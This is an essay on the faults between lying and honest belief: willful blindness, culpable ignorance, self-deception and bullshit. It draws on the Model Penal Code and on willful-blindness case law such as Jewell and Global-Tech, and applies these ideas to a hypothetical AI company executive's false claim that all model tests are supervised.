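# Willful blindness, culpable ignorance and bullshit: faults between lying and honest belief, and how they apply to AI executives

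## What lies between a lie and an honest mistake

A person who says something false may be lying or honestly mistaken, but lawyers and philosophers also recognize several faults that are neither. A speaker can avoid finding out whether her words are true, which is willful blindness. She can fail to learn something she should have known, which is culpable ignorance. Or she can speak without caring whether her words are true, which philosophers since Harry Frankfurt have called bullshit. Her listeners may end up with the same false belief in every case, but blame and legal liability differ because a court or critic has to show something different about her state of mind each time.

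These distinctions matter most when people have to rely on someone else's word about things they cannot check. Outsiders depend on the leaders of artificial intelligence (AI) companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI for much of what they know about how the companies test their AI systems (their "models"), what dangers the tests reveal and what the companies plan to do about them. When a leader's statement about these things turns out to be false, often neither of the obvious words, "lie" and "mistake", fits.

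### Lying and honest belief

Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying. The most widely accepted one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four parts: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. This excludes many kinds of deception. Keeping quiet about a defect is not lying, because the speaker makes no statement, and neither is giving a true but misleading answer. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Mary had a date with her ex-boyfriend Valentino last night. When her boyfriend John asks whether she has seen Valentino this week, she truthfully answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks.

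None of the four parts requires the statement to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, while believing that the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. The prisoner lied on the common definition, although what he said was true. But dictionaries and some philosophers count only false statements as lies.

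A bigger dispute is whether lying requires an intention to deceive. The philosopher Thomas Carson imagines a student who cheated in an exam and tells the dean that he did not. The student knows that the dean never punishes anyone who does not confess. He does not want the dean to believe him, and may enjoy thinking that the dean knows. Carson thinks this is still a lie, because the student vouches for something he believes to be false. Some critics reply that the student does intend to deceive. Others doubt that anyone can vouch for a statement to a listener who already knows it is false. Executives who speak to the public ordinarily want to be believed, so a definition that leaves the dispute open is enough here: lying is asserting something one believes to be false, normally in order to deceive.

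A speaker may have no belief either way about a claim she makes. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin counts her as a liar if she makes the claim without qualification, and Carson's definition would also cover someone who merely does not believe what she says. On the narrower definition, which requires her to believe the claim is false, she is not lying. She may well still be doing something wrong, and much of the interest of willful blindness and bullshit is in explaining what that wrong is.

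"Honest belief" has a weak sense and a strong one. In the weak sense, a person honestly believes whatever she really does believe, however poor her reasons. The House of Lords took that view in *Derry v. Peek*, an English case of 1889. The Nebraska Supreme Court retold it in *Nielsen v. Adams* (1986), quoting at length from Prosser and Keeton's textbook on civil wrongs. The directors of a tramway company had told investors in a prospectus that the company had the right to run its trams by steam, and it had no such right. An investor sued for deceit and lost. The judges accepted that the directors had believed their own statement, although they had no reasonable ground for it. (Prosser and Keeton thought this an extremely charitable reading of the evidence.)

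In the strong sense, honest belief means believing what one says after taking reasonable care to find out whether it is true. The *Model Penal Code*, a model criminal statute that the American Law Institute completed in 1962, similarly defines a "reasonable belief" as one that a person is neither reckless nor negligent in holding. The tramway directors had honest belief only in the weak sense. They were still at fault, though they had not lied, and civil courts recognize a lesser wrong for people in their position. In New Mexico, according to NMOneSource's *Negligent misrepresentations*, a speaker who had no reasonable ground for believing her statement can owe damages to those who relied on it. From here on, "honest belief" has the strong sense, since only that sense identifies a speaker who has done nothing wrong.

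### The Model Penal Code's four mental states

"Reckless" and "negligent" are technical terms, and they belong to a scale. The American Law Institute wrote its code for legislatures to adopt, and wanted them to give up older words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which have no fixed meaning, as Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains. In their place it offered four mental states. No part of the code has had more influence on American criminal law than its provisions on culpability, according to the law review article *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022). New Hampshire is one state whose legislature adopted all four terms. They run from most to least blameworthy, and a driver who hits a pedestrian could be in any of them:

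| Mental state | What it means | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | She wants the result | She steers at the man because she wants to hit him |
| Knowledge | She is practically certain of the result, whether or not she wants it | She flees the police through a packed crossing, sure that she will hit someone |
| Recklessness | She consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | She speeds down a crowded street, aware that she might hit someone |
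| Negligence | She fails to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk that she should have noticed | Her brakes have been grinding for weeks, and it never occurs to her that they might fail |

Recklessness and negligence, the two lower states, both require a "gross deviation" from what a law-abiding or reasonable person would do, so an everyday slip is not enough. The harm need not be likely, however. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021), Justice Elena Kagan noted that speeding through a crowded area may be reckless even when the chance of hitting anyone is far below half. She drew the scale's main dividing line between knowledge and recklessness. People who act with knowledge deliberately choose a harm they foresee, while reckless and negligent people show too little concern about a risk.

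That break can make a difference of years in prison. Charles Borden pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a felon, an offense that then carried at most ten years. Three earlier convictions for violent felonies would have raised the sentence to at least fifteen. One of his three was for reckless assault, and the Court held that a reckless offense could not count as a violent felony.

The line between recklessness and negligence matters just as much. Under the *Model Penal Code*, when a statute does not specify a mental state, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness. So a person who never noticed the risk is not guilty of such an offense, even if the risk was obvious to everyone else.

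### Three questions about a speaker

When the wrong consists in making a false statement, the four mental states measure how aware the speaker was that it was false. That is useful but rather coarse, since she can be unaware because she was careless, because she arranged not to find out, or because she was never interested in whether it was true. Three questions help distinguish these cases: what she believes about her statement, what she did to find out whether it is true, and whether she cares if it is.

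A liar says something she thinks is false, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what she says is true. Willful blindness and culpable ignorance both involve failing to find out what one should. In the philosophical study *Willful Ignorance and Self-Deception*, Kevin Lynch distinguishes them by what the person wants. The willfully ignorant person has good grounds for suspicion but chooses not to confirm it because she would rather not know. The culpably ignorant person has no wish to stay ignorant, but did something else when she should have been finding out.

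The law of fraud sorts speakers in a similar way. A plaintiff must prove scienter, the guilty state of mind. In the passage that the Nebraska court quoted in *Nielsen v. Adams*, Prosser and Keeton find scienter in a speaker who believes her statement is false, has no belief in it, or does not care whether it is true. They also find it in a speaker who claims to know something when she is aware that she does not. She deceives her listeners about how much she knows, even if she has no idea whether the fact is true. An honest but unreasonable belief counts only as negligence.

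In practice, it is harder to establish what a speaker believed than what they did to find out, because nobody can inspect a belief directly. Inquiry tends to leave traces, such as a report that someone received and did or did not open, or a briefing that an executive cancelled. Evidence about inquiry therefore often has to stand in for evidence about belief. Prosser and Keeton likewise treat the unreasonableness of a belief, when it is extreme enough, as strong evidence that the speaker never held it.

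### One false sentence, five speakers

Suppose the head of an imaginary AI company tells a reporter, "We test our models only under constant supervision." This is false, because for some weeks engineers have left tests running overnight with nobody watching. Here are five people who might have said it.

The liar has read the test records. She knows about the night runs and wants the reporter to believe that there are none.

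The willfully blind speaker has not read the records. Last month an engineer told her that the night runs made him nervous, and she now thinks it very likely that nobody watches them. She could find out in a minute, but she tells her deputy to stop sending her the records so that she can keep saying the sentence. Courts that treat willful blindness as knowledge look for both a belief that the fact is highly probable and a deliberate step to avoid learning it.

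The culpably ignorant speaker believes the sentence and has never suspected that it might be false. Her job includes reading a monthly safety report, and the March issue described the night runs, but she skipped it to prepare for a conference. Any blame she deserves stems from skipping that report, the kind of earlier lapse that the philosopher Holly Smith calls a benighting act.

The bullshitter has no opinion about the night runs. When the reporter asked about safety, she said the sort of thing a responsible company would say, and she would have said it whether or not it was true. She also hides her indifference to the truth, which is part of what Frankfurt meant by "bullshit."

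The honestly mistaken speaker asked the head of testing last week. She then checked the records herself and found a supervisor's name beside every run. She had no reason to suspect that one of the supervisors was signing in and going home.

All five speakers give the reporter the same eight-word sentence, but they would react differently to a reliable account of the night runs. The liar would learn nothing new. The willfully blind speaker would get the confirmation she had been avoiding, and the bullshitter would want to know what to say now. The other two would both be surprised, and both ought to correct the record, but only one of them would have to explain why she had not known since March. Any of the five who repeated the sentence after reading and believing the account would be lying. The date of a statement, and what information had reached the speaker by then, can therefore matter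 as much as its wording.

### Four kinds of statement

The sentence about supervision is a factual claim that anyone with accurate records can check, but much of what executives say cannot be checked that way.

"Our testing is safe enough" is an opinion, and "Our next model will need no supervision" is a forecast. A forecast can fail without having been dishonest or even careless. But either statement implies that the speaker believes it and knows of nothing that plainly contradicts it, and that implication can mislead. A critic therefore has to find out whether she believed it and what she knew at the time.

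"We will never run a test without supervision" is a promise, and someone who makes it implies that she intends to keep it. If she has no such intention and makes the promise to get someone to rely on it, she commits promissory fraud. Breaking the promise later proves little by itself about what she intended when she made it, because people break promises for many reasons, including a change of mind.

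The claim "I had no idea that those tests ran unsupervised" is about the speaker's own past state of mind, so the test records alone cannot disprove it. It may also be true because she deliberately avoided finding out. Lynch describes a corporate or political boss who presses his subordinates for results, on the unspoken understanding that if they break the law, he does not want to hear about it. He can then truthfully deny knowing. He may not even care whether they broke the law, as long as he gets his results. Judging a claim like his requires asking what he suspected and why he never looked, as well as whether he knew.

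### Self-deception

A person may also say "I had no idea" because she has deceived herself. Self-deception is forming or keeping a false belief, against the evidence one has, because of a wish, fear or other motive. Unlike someone who is merely ignorant, a self-deceived person has met the unwelcome evidence and treated it with bias. *Self-Deception* (Van Leeuwen, 2013) gives the example of a businesswoman whose firm shows signs of failing, but who insists that things are picking up and even takes out a loan.

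A willfully blind person remains conscious of her suspicion but chooses not to investigate it, whereas a self-deceiver persuades himself of something more comfortable. Lynch illustrates the difference with the example of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. Speer wrote in his memoirs that a friend had warned him never to visit a certain concentration camp, and that he asked nobody about it because he did not want to know. If his account is true, which is disputed, he was willfully blind. If he had gone on to persuade himself that his friend was easily shocked or had seen an isolated incident, he would have been deceiving himself. Lynch thinks willful blindness is generally worse than self-deception, because the person chooses it and can be fully aware of doing so.

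The border between self-deception and willful blindness is less sharp than this makes it sound. Philosophers disagree about nearly everything to do with self-deception, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006). Alfred Mele, who developed one of the most detailed accounts of it, describes a self-deceiver who consciously thinks there is a significant chance she is wrong. She has doubts, as a willfully blind person does, but she has settled on an answer despite them, which the willfully blind person has not done.

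What a person actually believed can decide a legal case. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless she actually believes that it does not exist. An executive who had convinced herself that the night runs had a supervisor could use that exception, but one who still suspected they had none and avoided finding out could not.

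## The willful-blindness rule in law

Many crimes, and some civil wrongs, require knowledge. To be guilty, a courier must know that she is carrying drugs, and a dealer in stolen goods must know that they were stolen. People can exploit this requirement by deliberately avoiding the knowledge, so for well over a century judges have treated some chosen ignorance as knowledge. They have had more trouble deciding which ignorance qualifies, because a rule that is too narrow lets people escape liability by not looking, while one that is too broad lets juries convict people who were only careless.

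### An ironmonger and a banker

Wilson's *The Doctrine of Wilful Blindness* traces the rule to English forgery cases of the early nineteenth century. Lawyers more often trace it to a remark in *Regina v. Sleep* (1861). Prosecutors accused Sleep, an ironmonger, of possessing copper that bore the government's mark. The jury did not find that he knew about the mark, and the judges quashed his conviction. One of them, Mr Justice Willes, remarked that the jury had not found that Sleep willfully avoided knowing, either, which implied that such a finding might have supported a conviction.

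The U.S. Supreme Court also ruled for the defendant in its first important case on the subject. The defendant, Spurr, was president of the Commercial National Bank of Nashville, which failed in March 1893. In the months before, he had certified four checks, worth a total of $95,641.95, for a firm of cotton traders whose account was overdrawn. Certifying a check means vouching that the account holds enough money to cover it, and a bank officer who willfully certified a check when the account did not could go to prison for five years. Spurr said in his defense that he had asked the cashier about each check, or the exchange clerk if the cashier was out, and had been told each time that the account could cover it. There was evidence that the cashier had been misleading Spurr, the directors and the federal regulator about the account.

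The jury convicted Spurr, and he received two and a half years. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial in *Spurr v. United States* (1899). During deliberations, the jurors had asked about the law, and the trial judge had read them the section that made such certifications unlawful, but not the one that made them a crime only when willful. Chief Justice Melville Fuller explained that a jury could presume an evil design if the officer "purposely keeps himself in ignorance" of whether the money is there, or if he "is grossly indifferent to his duty" to find out.

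Fuller's sentence covers two different kinds of people. The man who purposely keeps himself in ignorance has a plan, while the grossly indifferent man may never have thought about the account. When the Court returned to the subject in 2011, it quoted only the words about purpose. Much of the argument between those two decisions, and since, has been about whether indifference should count.

### A car from Tijuana

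The leading modern case began in a bar in Tijuana, where a stranger who called himself Ray offered to sell marijuana to a man named Jewell and his friend. They declined, and he then offered $100 to whoever would drive a car back to Los Angeles. The friend refused because, he testified, it "didn't sound right", but Jewell accepted. At the border, customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the back seat.

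Jewell testified he had not known it was there. According to a drug enforcement agent, Jewell had said he thought there was probably something illegal in the car, and had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk. When he found nothing, he assumed the people at the border would find nothing either. He admitted at trial that he had seen a "void" in the trunk and had not investigated it.

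In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the jurors could have concluded that the defendant knew about the marijuana and was lying, or that he had deliberately avoided finding out. The trial judge told them that they could convict even in the second case, provided that his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. Nine of the thirteen judges on the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, approved. They thought deliberate ignorance as blameworthy as knowledge, a claim that moral philosophers dispute. They also argued that people ordinarily say they "know" things of which they are less than absolutely certain, so a person can act knowingly if she is aware of a high probability that something is true. Finally, they worried that if only positive knowledge counted, drug traffickers would use deliberate ignorance as a defense.

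The argument from ordinary language follows section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, which treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge unless the person actually believes the opposite. Courts often call this the code's version of willful blindness. Simons (2022), in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, considers that label highly misleading because the section does not mention avoidance. Under the code, someone who thinks it highly probable that her car contains drugs, and has no contrary belief, knows that it does, even if she never avoided a chance to look.

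The section also covers only existing facts, not the future results of a person's conduct, as the drafters' commentary (quoted in *Jewell*) explains. An executive's statement that engineers ran a safety test last month concerns an existing fact, but a statement that the next model will not injure anyone concerns a future result.

Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on the Ninth Circuit, dissented in *Jewell* with three colleagues. He accepted the code's definition but objected to the trial judge's jury instruction. The instruction did not require Jewell to be aware of a high probability that the car held drugs. Kennedy gave the example of a child on vacation in Mexico whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package. The child may fully intend to take it home without finding out what is inside, yet he is innocent. The instruction also did not protect a defendant who actually believed that the car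 held no drugs. Finally, it allowed the jury to convict a man even if the jury found that he was ignorant, although the statute required knowledge.

Kennedy lost the vote, but the majority conceded that it would have been better to tell the jury about the high-probability requirement and the exception for a defendant who actually believed otherwise. Both are now in the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Deliberate Ignorance*.

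### The copied fryer

By 2011 almost every federal appeals court had adopted some form of the rule, and the Supreme Court took it up in a patent dispute about deep fryers. The French company SEB had invented a home fryer whose outside stayed cool and obtained a US patent for it in 1991. The fryer sold well. In 1997 Sunbeam, an American competitor, asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech Appliances, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything but its cosmetic features. SEB had made that fryer for a foreign market, so it had no US patent markings.

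Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether it had the right to sell its product, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's design. The lawyer missed SEB's patent. In August 1997 he wrote a letter stating that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found. That month Pentalpha began selling fryers to Sunbeam, which undercut SEB's price. SEB sued Sunbeam in March 1998. Pentalpha heard about the lawsuit in April and then sold fryers to two more American retailers. After settling with Sunbeam, SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent, and won before a jury.

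SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before April 1998. But the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, decided it was enough that Pentalpha had "deliberately disregarded a known risk" that SEB had a patent. The court called this a form of actual knowledge.

In the Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), all nine justices agreed that inducing patent infringement requires knowledge, and eight accepted willful blindness as a substitute. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the eight, held that the defendant must himself believe that a fact is highly probable and must take deliberate action to avoid learning of it. He found that the Federal Circuit's standard, deliberate indifference to a known risk, required neither, because a known risk may be small and a person can be deliberately indifferent to it without trying to stay ignorant.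 Willful blindness, he wrote, goes beyond recklessness, and a willfully blind defendant "can almost be said to have actually known the critical facts".

Pentalpha still lost, because Alito thought a jury could easily have found that both conditions were met. The company had researched the market, and its decision to copy almost the whole fryer suggested that it recognized valuable new technology of the kind someone would have patented. Its chief executive, John Sham, held US patents himself and knew that products for overseas markets usually lack US patent markings, yet Pentalpha copied an overseas model for an American customer. Alito could think of no motive for withholding SEB's design from the lawyer except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability". When asked at trial whether the lawyer would have done better if he had known about the design, Sham replied only that a patent search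 is not an easy job.

Pentalpha had made an inquiry, since it had paid a professional to look and had his opinion in writing. Spurr, the banker, had also relied on other people's answers, but he asked people who should have known, and nothing suggests that he withheld information they needed, as Pentalpha did. An inquiry is evidence of good faith only if the person who commissions it shares what they already know.

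Kennedy, by now a justice of the Supreme Court, was the only dissenter. In his opinion, which FindLaw reproduces in full, he objected that willful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not extend a statute by analogy. If Congress wanted to punish something it considered just as bad as knowledge, it could say so. He also thought the extension unnecessary, because juries can never directly observe what a defendant knew and routinely infer it from conduct, including attempts to avoid evidence. Copying the fryer and misleading the lawyer might well have shown that Pentalpha knew.

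The jury had never heard the test that Alito announced, so it had never found that Pentalpha met it. Kennedy would have sent the case back for the appeals court to review the trial transcript, which ran to more than 1,000 pages. The majority refused, partly because Pentalpha had not challenged the jury instructions in its earlier appeal.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, the decision was the first in which the Court held that proof of willful blindness can replace actual knowledge, and its standard could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. Kennedy complained that the Court had adopted that standard in a civil case, without hearing from criminal defense lawyers.

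### How probable is "highly probable"?

Neither the Court nor the drafters of the *Model Penal Code* put a number on "high probability". Simons argues that the drafters must have meant more than 50 percent, because a reckless person is already aware of a "substantial" risk and a "high" probability has to be greater than that. The drafters' commentary also describes an Ohio statute, which required only that a fact be "probable", as broader than the code. Simons doubts that most judges who use the phrase "high probability" realize how demanding it was probably meant to be.

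The defendant herself must have been nearly certain. It is not enough that a reasonable person in her position would have been, although the plainer the signs, the less likely a jury is to believe that she missed them. Wilson describes an Ontario man who, over several months, bought large quantities of a supermarket's stock from three of its employees at half the retail price. He said he believed their story about a staff arrangement to buy at wholesale. The appeal court upheld his conviction, noting that the sellers' youth and the amount of perishable food they offered would have made any honest man suspicious.

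A general awareness that things go wrong is not enough for willful blindness. The English legal scholar Glanville Williams, on whom both Alito and the *Jewell* majority relied, pointed out that there is almost always a bare possibility that the goods one is buying were once stolen. A buyer's failure to ask becomes suspicious only when she has a more specific reason to suspect theft.

The exception for contrary belief raises the question of whether Jewell could have thought it 70 percent likely that the car held marijuana and still believed that it did not. Simons finds the exception difficult to justify if the threshold for high probability is above 50 percent. Kennedy, in his *Global-Tech* dissent, thought a manufacturer could believe there is a high probability that its device infringes a patent and still conclude that it does not. Philosophers disagree about how belief relates to confidence,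 so their work is unlikely to help courts much. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction includes the exception, but the Supreme Court's two conditions do not. An executive who has convinced herself that all is well may therefore have a defense in one court but have to argue for it in another.

### What counts as a deliberate step

The clearest cases involve conduct that others can observe, such as destroying a document or telling an assistant not to ask. Alito seems to require such conduct in his opinion, since he faulted the Federal Circuit for not demanding "active efforts" to avoid knowledge.

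In 2006 the Seventh Circuit accepted less, holding that avoidance could be purely psychological, consisting in "a cutting off of one's normal curiosity by an effort of will". The judges admitted that a person who suppresses her curiosity behaves exactly like one who was never curious, though only the first is willfully blind. The court has since sounded less sure. In 2015 the judge who wrote its opinion in *United States v. Macias* thought the phrase smacked of folk psychology, and admitted using it himself in an earlier case. In 2019 another panel warned that the law does not expect every defendant to behave like Curious George, the inquisitive monkey in the children's books. Simons, who reviews these decisions, finds it troubling that prosecutors might satisfy the second condition merely by proving that a defendant decided not to ask.

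### Why failing to ask is usually not enough

Judges have long resisted convicting people simply for failing to ask questions. The English judge Patrick Devlin said in 1951 that "merely neglecting to make inquiries is not knowledge at all". Williams explained that if failing to inquire were enough by itself, willful blindness would be indistinguishable from negligence, and people could be convicted under statutes that require knowledge even though they lacked it.

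In *The Zamora*, an English case that Wilson quotes, Lord Sumner distinguished two kinds of people who do not know something because they do not want to. The first finds the subject tedious or distasteful and leaves it alone. Sumner called her ignorance willful but real. The second already knows the substance and avoids the details because they would make her denials awkward. Sumner considered her ignorance a mere "affectation and disguise". On his account, an executive who never reads technical reports because they bore her may be a bad executive, but she is not pretending to be ignorant.

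Failing to ask a question can be evidence of willful blindness when asking would have been natural. In *Macias* the defendant was smuggling money from the United States into Mexico and never asked where it came from. The Seventh Circuit held that he had no need to know, so his failure to ask did not show that he was deliberately avoiding learning that it was drug money. But the court allowed that in other circumstances a failure to ask may be "a ducking of responsibility", and perhaps the equivalent of taking evasive action. A chief executive with a duty to oversee testing would find it harder than a courier to argue that she had no need to know the results.

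A buyer who asks once and then gives up may still be convicted. Wilson's history describes two Canadian cases in which buyers asked questions and were convicted anyway. In one, a man buying very cheap copper asked the seller where he had got it. The seller answered "Never mind" and said they would take it to Hamilton if he did not want it. The buyer asked nothing more, and the judge convicted him, reasoning that he had stopped there to avoid learning that the copper was stolen. In the other case, a man asked twice whether some cheap tires were stolen, and the seller assured him both times that they were not. A divided court upheld his conviction, although most of the judges discussed only whether the tires had been properly identified. One dissenting judge asked what more the man could have done, short of refusing to buy. The first buyer should have become more suspicious when the seller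 evaded his question, whereas the second received a direct answer that he might have relied on.

A defendant may also have a respectable reason for not looking. In *United States v. Heredia* (2007), another Ninth Circuit case, a driver said she had begun to suspect drugs in her car only when she was on the highway and could not safely stop. The philosopher Deborah Hellman gives the example of a lawyer who, out of professional duty, does not investigate her doubts about a client's testimony. Reasons like these make no difference on a literal reading of *Global-Tech*. Some appeals courts, including the Eleventh Circuit, avoid the problem by requiring that the defendant stayed ignorant in order to have a defense later. The Ninth Circuit does not require that motive, but it excludes choices made under coercion or in an emergency. Simons proposes a middle course, under which the decision to remain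 ignorant must be culpable, whatever the motive.

### Blind eyes in England and Canada

English judges often speak of "blind-eye knowledge", after Admiral Nelson, who is supposed to have put a telescope to his blind eye at the Battle of Copenhagen so as not to see a signal to withdraw. The House of Lords explained the idea in *The Star Sea* (2001), a marine insurance case. A ship had caught fire, and its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the owners had known it was unfit to go to sea. Lord Scott said that blind-eye knowledge requires a firmly based suspicion about specific facts and a deliberate decision to avoid confirming it. The owners had been negligent about fire safety, perhaps badly, but the insurers lost because they had not shown that the owners had turned a blind eye.

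Lord Scott's two conditions look much like Alito's, though he required a well-founded suspicion and Alito required a belief in a high probability. He also treated the avoidance as a decision, so a defendant can meet this condition by deciding not to ask, without giving orders or hiding papers.

The *Model Penal Code* excuses a genuine contrary belief, but the Supreme Court of Canada did not in *Sansregret v. The Queen* (1985). A man had broken into his former partner's home and threatened her, and she agreed to sex because she feared for her life. Much the same had happened a few weeks earlier, and he knew that she had complained of rape. The trial judge acquitted him after finding that he honestly believed she had consented. The Supreme Court held that he had blinded himself to the obvious, and that the law treats a person who does so as knowing the truth, so his belief that she had consented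 was irrelevant. The court also distinguished willful blindness from recklessness, in which a person sees a risk and takes it. A willfully blind person realizes that he needs to inquire but chooses not to because he does not want to know the truth.

The same court tightened its language in *R. v. Briscoe* (2010). Briscoe had driven a group and a 13-year-old girl to a golf course, where members of the group raped and murdered her. He told the police that he had let the others know he did not want to see what they were going to do. The trial judge acquitted him because prosecutors had not proved that he knew their plans. The Supreme Court upheld an order for a new trial because the judge should have considered whether Briscoe had strong suspicions and chose not to confirm them. Justice Louise Charron suggested "deliberate ignorance" as a better name because it conveys that a person has actively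 suppressed a suspicion, rather than simply failed to inquire.

North Carolina's highest court rejects the willful-blindness rule, and Simons notes that state courts endorse it less often than federal courts do.

### Executives and the ostrich instruction

American lawyers call a judge's instruction to the jury on willful blindness an "ostrich instruction". The Ninth Circuit's version allows jurors to find that a defendant acted knowingly if she was aware of a high probability of some fact and deliberately avoided learning the truth. They may not do so if she actually believed otherwise, or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

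Layers of subordinates insulate a chief executive, and without a document or a cooperative witness, prosecutors can find it very difficult to prove what information reached him. The ostrich instruction appeals to them because it lets jurors convict if they are convinced that the executive avoided knowing, even if they are not convinced that he knew.

Bernard Ebbers was chief executive of WorldCom, the telephone company that collapsed in 2002 after an accounting fraud of about $11 billion. At his trial in 2005 he testified that he had not known about the fraud and had left the accounts to others. Scott Sullivan, the company's chief financial officer, testified that he had told Ebbers. The trial judge gave an ostrich instruction, the jury convicted Ebbers, and he was sentenced to 25 years in prison. He challenged the instruction on appeal, and the Second Circuit in New York upheld the conviction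 in 2006.

The instruction suited that case fairly well, because Ebbers claimed ignorance. It was a more awkward fit for the prosecution of Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of the energy company Enron. His lawyers argued mainly that Enron had been a sound business and that, apart from thefts by its finance chief and a few others, there had been no fraud for him to know about. The judge still gave an ostrich instruction, and in 2006 the jury convicted Skilling of conspiracy, securities fraud, insider trading and making false representations to auditors.

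Skilling was sentenced to 292 months, a little over 24 years. He challenged the jury instructions, among much else, but the Fifth Circuit (2009), the federal appeals court for Texas, upheld his convictions. In 2010 the Supreme Court set aside part of that ruling over a different issue, the scope of a law against depriving others of "honest services". The Fifth Circuit then denied him a new trial, according to JURIST's *Federal appeals court denies new trial for ex-Enron CEO* (2011). A judge later cut his sentence to 14 years.

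Defense lawyers object that ostrich instructions let juries convict for negligence. A juror who thinks "He must have known, and if he didn't, he should have" has moved from knowledge to negligence, and may believe the instruction allows it. Jurors are most tempted to reason this way about chief executives, whose job is to know what their companies are doing. A guilty verdict does not show whether the jurors decided that the defendant knew, that he deliberately avoided learning the truth, or that he should have been paying attention.

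Appeals courts usually answer that the instruction itself rules out negligence. Federal Tax Crimes (2015) describes a case in which the defendants argued that the Fifth Circuit's standard wording allowed conviction for something closer to recklessness than to knowledge, contrary to *Global-Tech*. The court replied that it had decided in 2012 that the wording met the Supreme Court's standard. That decision doesn't show how jurors understand the wording. Simons supports willful blindness in principle, but he would prefer that courts stop using the rule until researchers have tested whether people can apply it accurately and consistently. Failing that, he would have courts narrow it sharply.

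### What a prosecutor would need from an AI company

The imaginary AI executive would have satisfied both of Alito's conditions, because she thought it very likely that nobody watched the night runs and she stopped her deputy from sending her the records. If a law made her liable for her statement about constant supervision only if she knew it was false, she could not defend herself by saying that she hadn't read the records.

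Small changes to the story would make the case much weaker. If she had never spoken to her deputy and had just left the records unread in her inbox, a prosecutor would struggle to identify a deliberate action under *Global-Tech*. He might do better in the Seventh Circuit, but he would still have to prove that she left them unread because she feared what they contained, and not because she had 400 other messages. If no engineer had told her that the night runs worried him, the case would fail at the first condition, however negligent she had been.

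The case against her would also be stronger if she had asked the head of testing about the night runs, been told "You don't want to get into that", and dropped the subject, as the buyer of the copper did. The same would be true if she had hired outside evaluators to certify the company's testing and given them only the daytime records. She would then have a favorable report to show the public, much as Pentalpha had its lawyer's letter, but the report would count against her once someone discovered what she had held back.

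In each version the prosecutor would need evidence from before she made the statement. The most useful evidence would probably be the list of people who received the test records, the date her name came off it, and whatever she wrote when she asked for the change. Her deputy could testify about the reason she gave. If she said the records were too long, a jury would have to decide whether to believe her, but if she said she would rather be able to say that she had not seen them, that remark would give the prosecutor the proof.

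## Whether choosing not to know is as bad as knowing

Courts usually justify treating willful blindness as knowledge by saying that it is just as blameworthy, a claim legal writers call the equal-culpability thesis. The majority in *Jewell* relied on it, and most other courts have accepted it, but hardly anyone has argued for it. Husak and Callender (1994), in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, found only one explicit argument, by the legal scholars Rollin Perkins and Ronald Boyce. Perkins and Boyce wrote that no honest person would deliberately avoid the truth for fear of learning that her plans were illegal. Husak and Callender agreed, but replied that this shows only that the willfully blind person does something wrong. She might still be less blameworthy than someone who knows, since some dishonest people are worse than others.

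Courts would not need the thesis if willful blindness were simply a kind of knowledge. Sometimes it is, because a courier may have seen and heard enough to know what is in a suitcase without opening it. But Husak and Callender imagine two men, Smith and Jones, who each find a gem and correctly believe, on the same evidence, that it is a diamond. Smith wants to make sure but cannot find a jeweler. Jones has a ruby and knows that a diamond would scratch it, but he does not try the test because he would rather not know. If Smith's evidence is too weak to give him knowledge, so is Jones's, because refusing to do the test does not add to his evidence.

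So a court that convicts someone like Jones of acting "knowingly" accepts a substitute for knowledge. Husak and Callender think this would be outrageous unless the substitute were as culpable as knowledge. Simons also worries that judges have largely assumed, without examining the question, that the legislators who wrote "knowingly" into a statute would have accepted a substitute at all.

The law professor Robin Charlow, whose 1992 article Husak and Callender discuss, also held that the law should punish willful ignorance as knowledge only when the two are comparably reprehensible. She combined two three-way distinctions to get nine possible definitions of willful ignorance. Willful ignorance could easily be as culpable as knowledge under some of these definitions but not others. Charlow also described features that typically make willful ignorance blameworthy, and Husak and Callender infer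 that a person who lacks some of them is presumably less culpable.

### Suspicion, opportunity and motive

Husak and Callender's own definition of willful ignorance has four requirements. The person suspects that some incriminating fact is true. She has good reason to suspect it. She could find out by quick, reliable and ordinary means, but does not. And she wants to stay ignorant so that she will have a defense if she is caught. The last requirement excludes people who fail to look because they are lazy or incurious, though they may be reckless.

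The definition does not require a belief that the fact is highly probable, although the *Model Penal Code* and *Global-Tech* both do. Husak and Callender imagine a stranger abroad who offers two American tourists $100 to carry a suitcase home but will not say what is in it. They refuse. He then offers them $100 each to carry one suitcase each, and promises that one is empty. They accept, and customs officers find drugs in the other. Neither tourist thought it highly probable that his own suitcase held drugs. With three tourists and two empty suitcases, each would have thought it unlikely. Husak and Callender still regard the carrier as willfully ignorant, because anyone who would have convicted him for accepting the first offer is unlikely to acquit him for accepting the second. They accept that he is less culpable the less he suspects.

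They decline to say whether the equal-culpability thesis is true, because nobody has an adequate theory for measuring culpability. They expect that some willfully ignorant people will prove as culpable as those who know, others less culpable, and a few more so.

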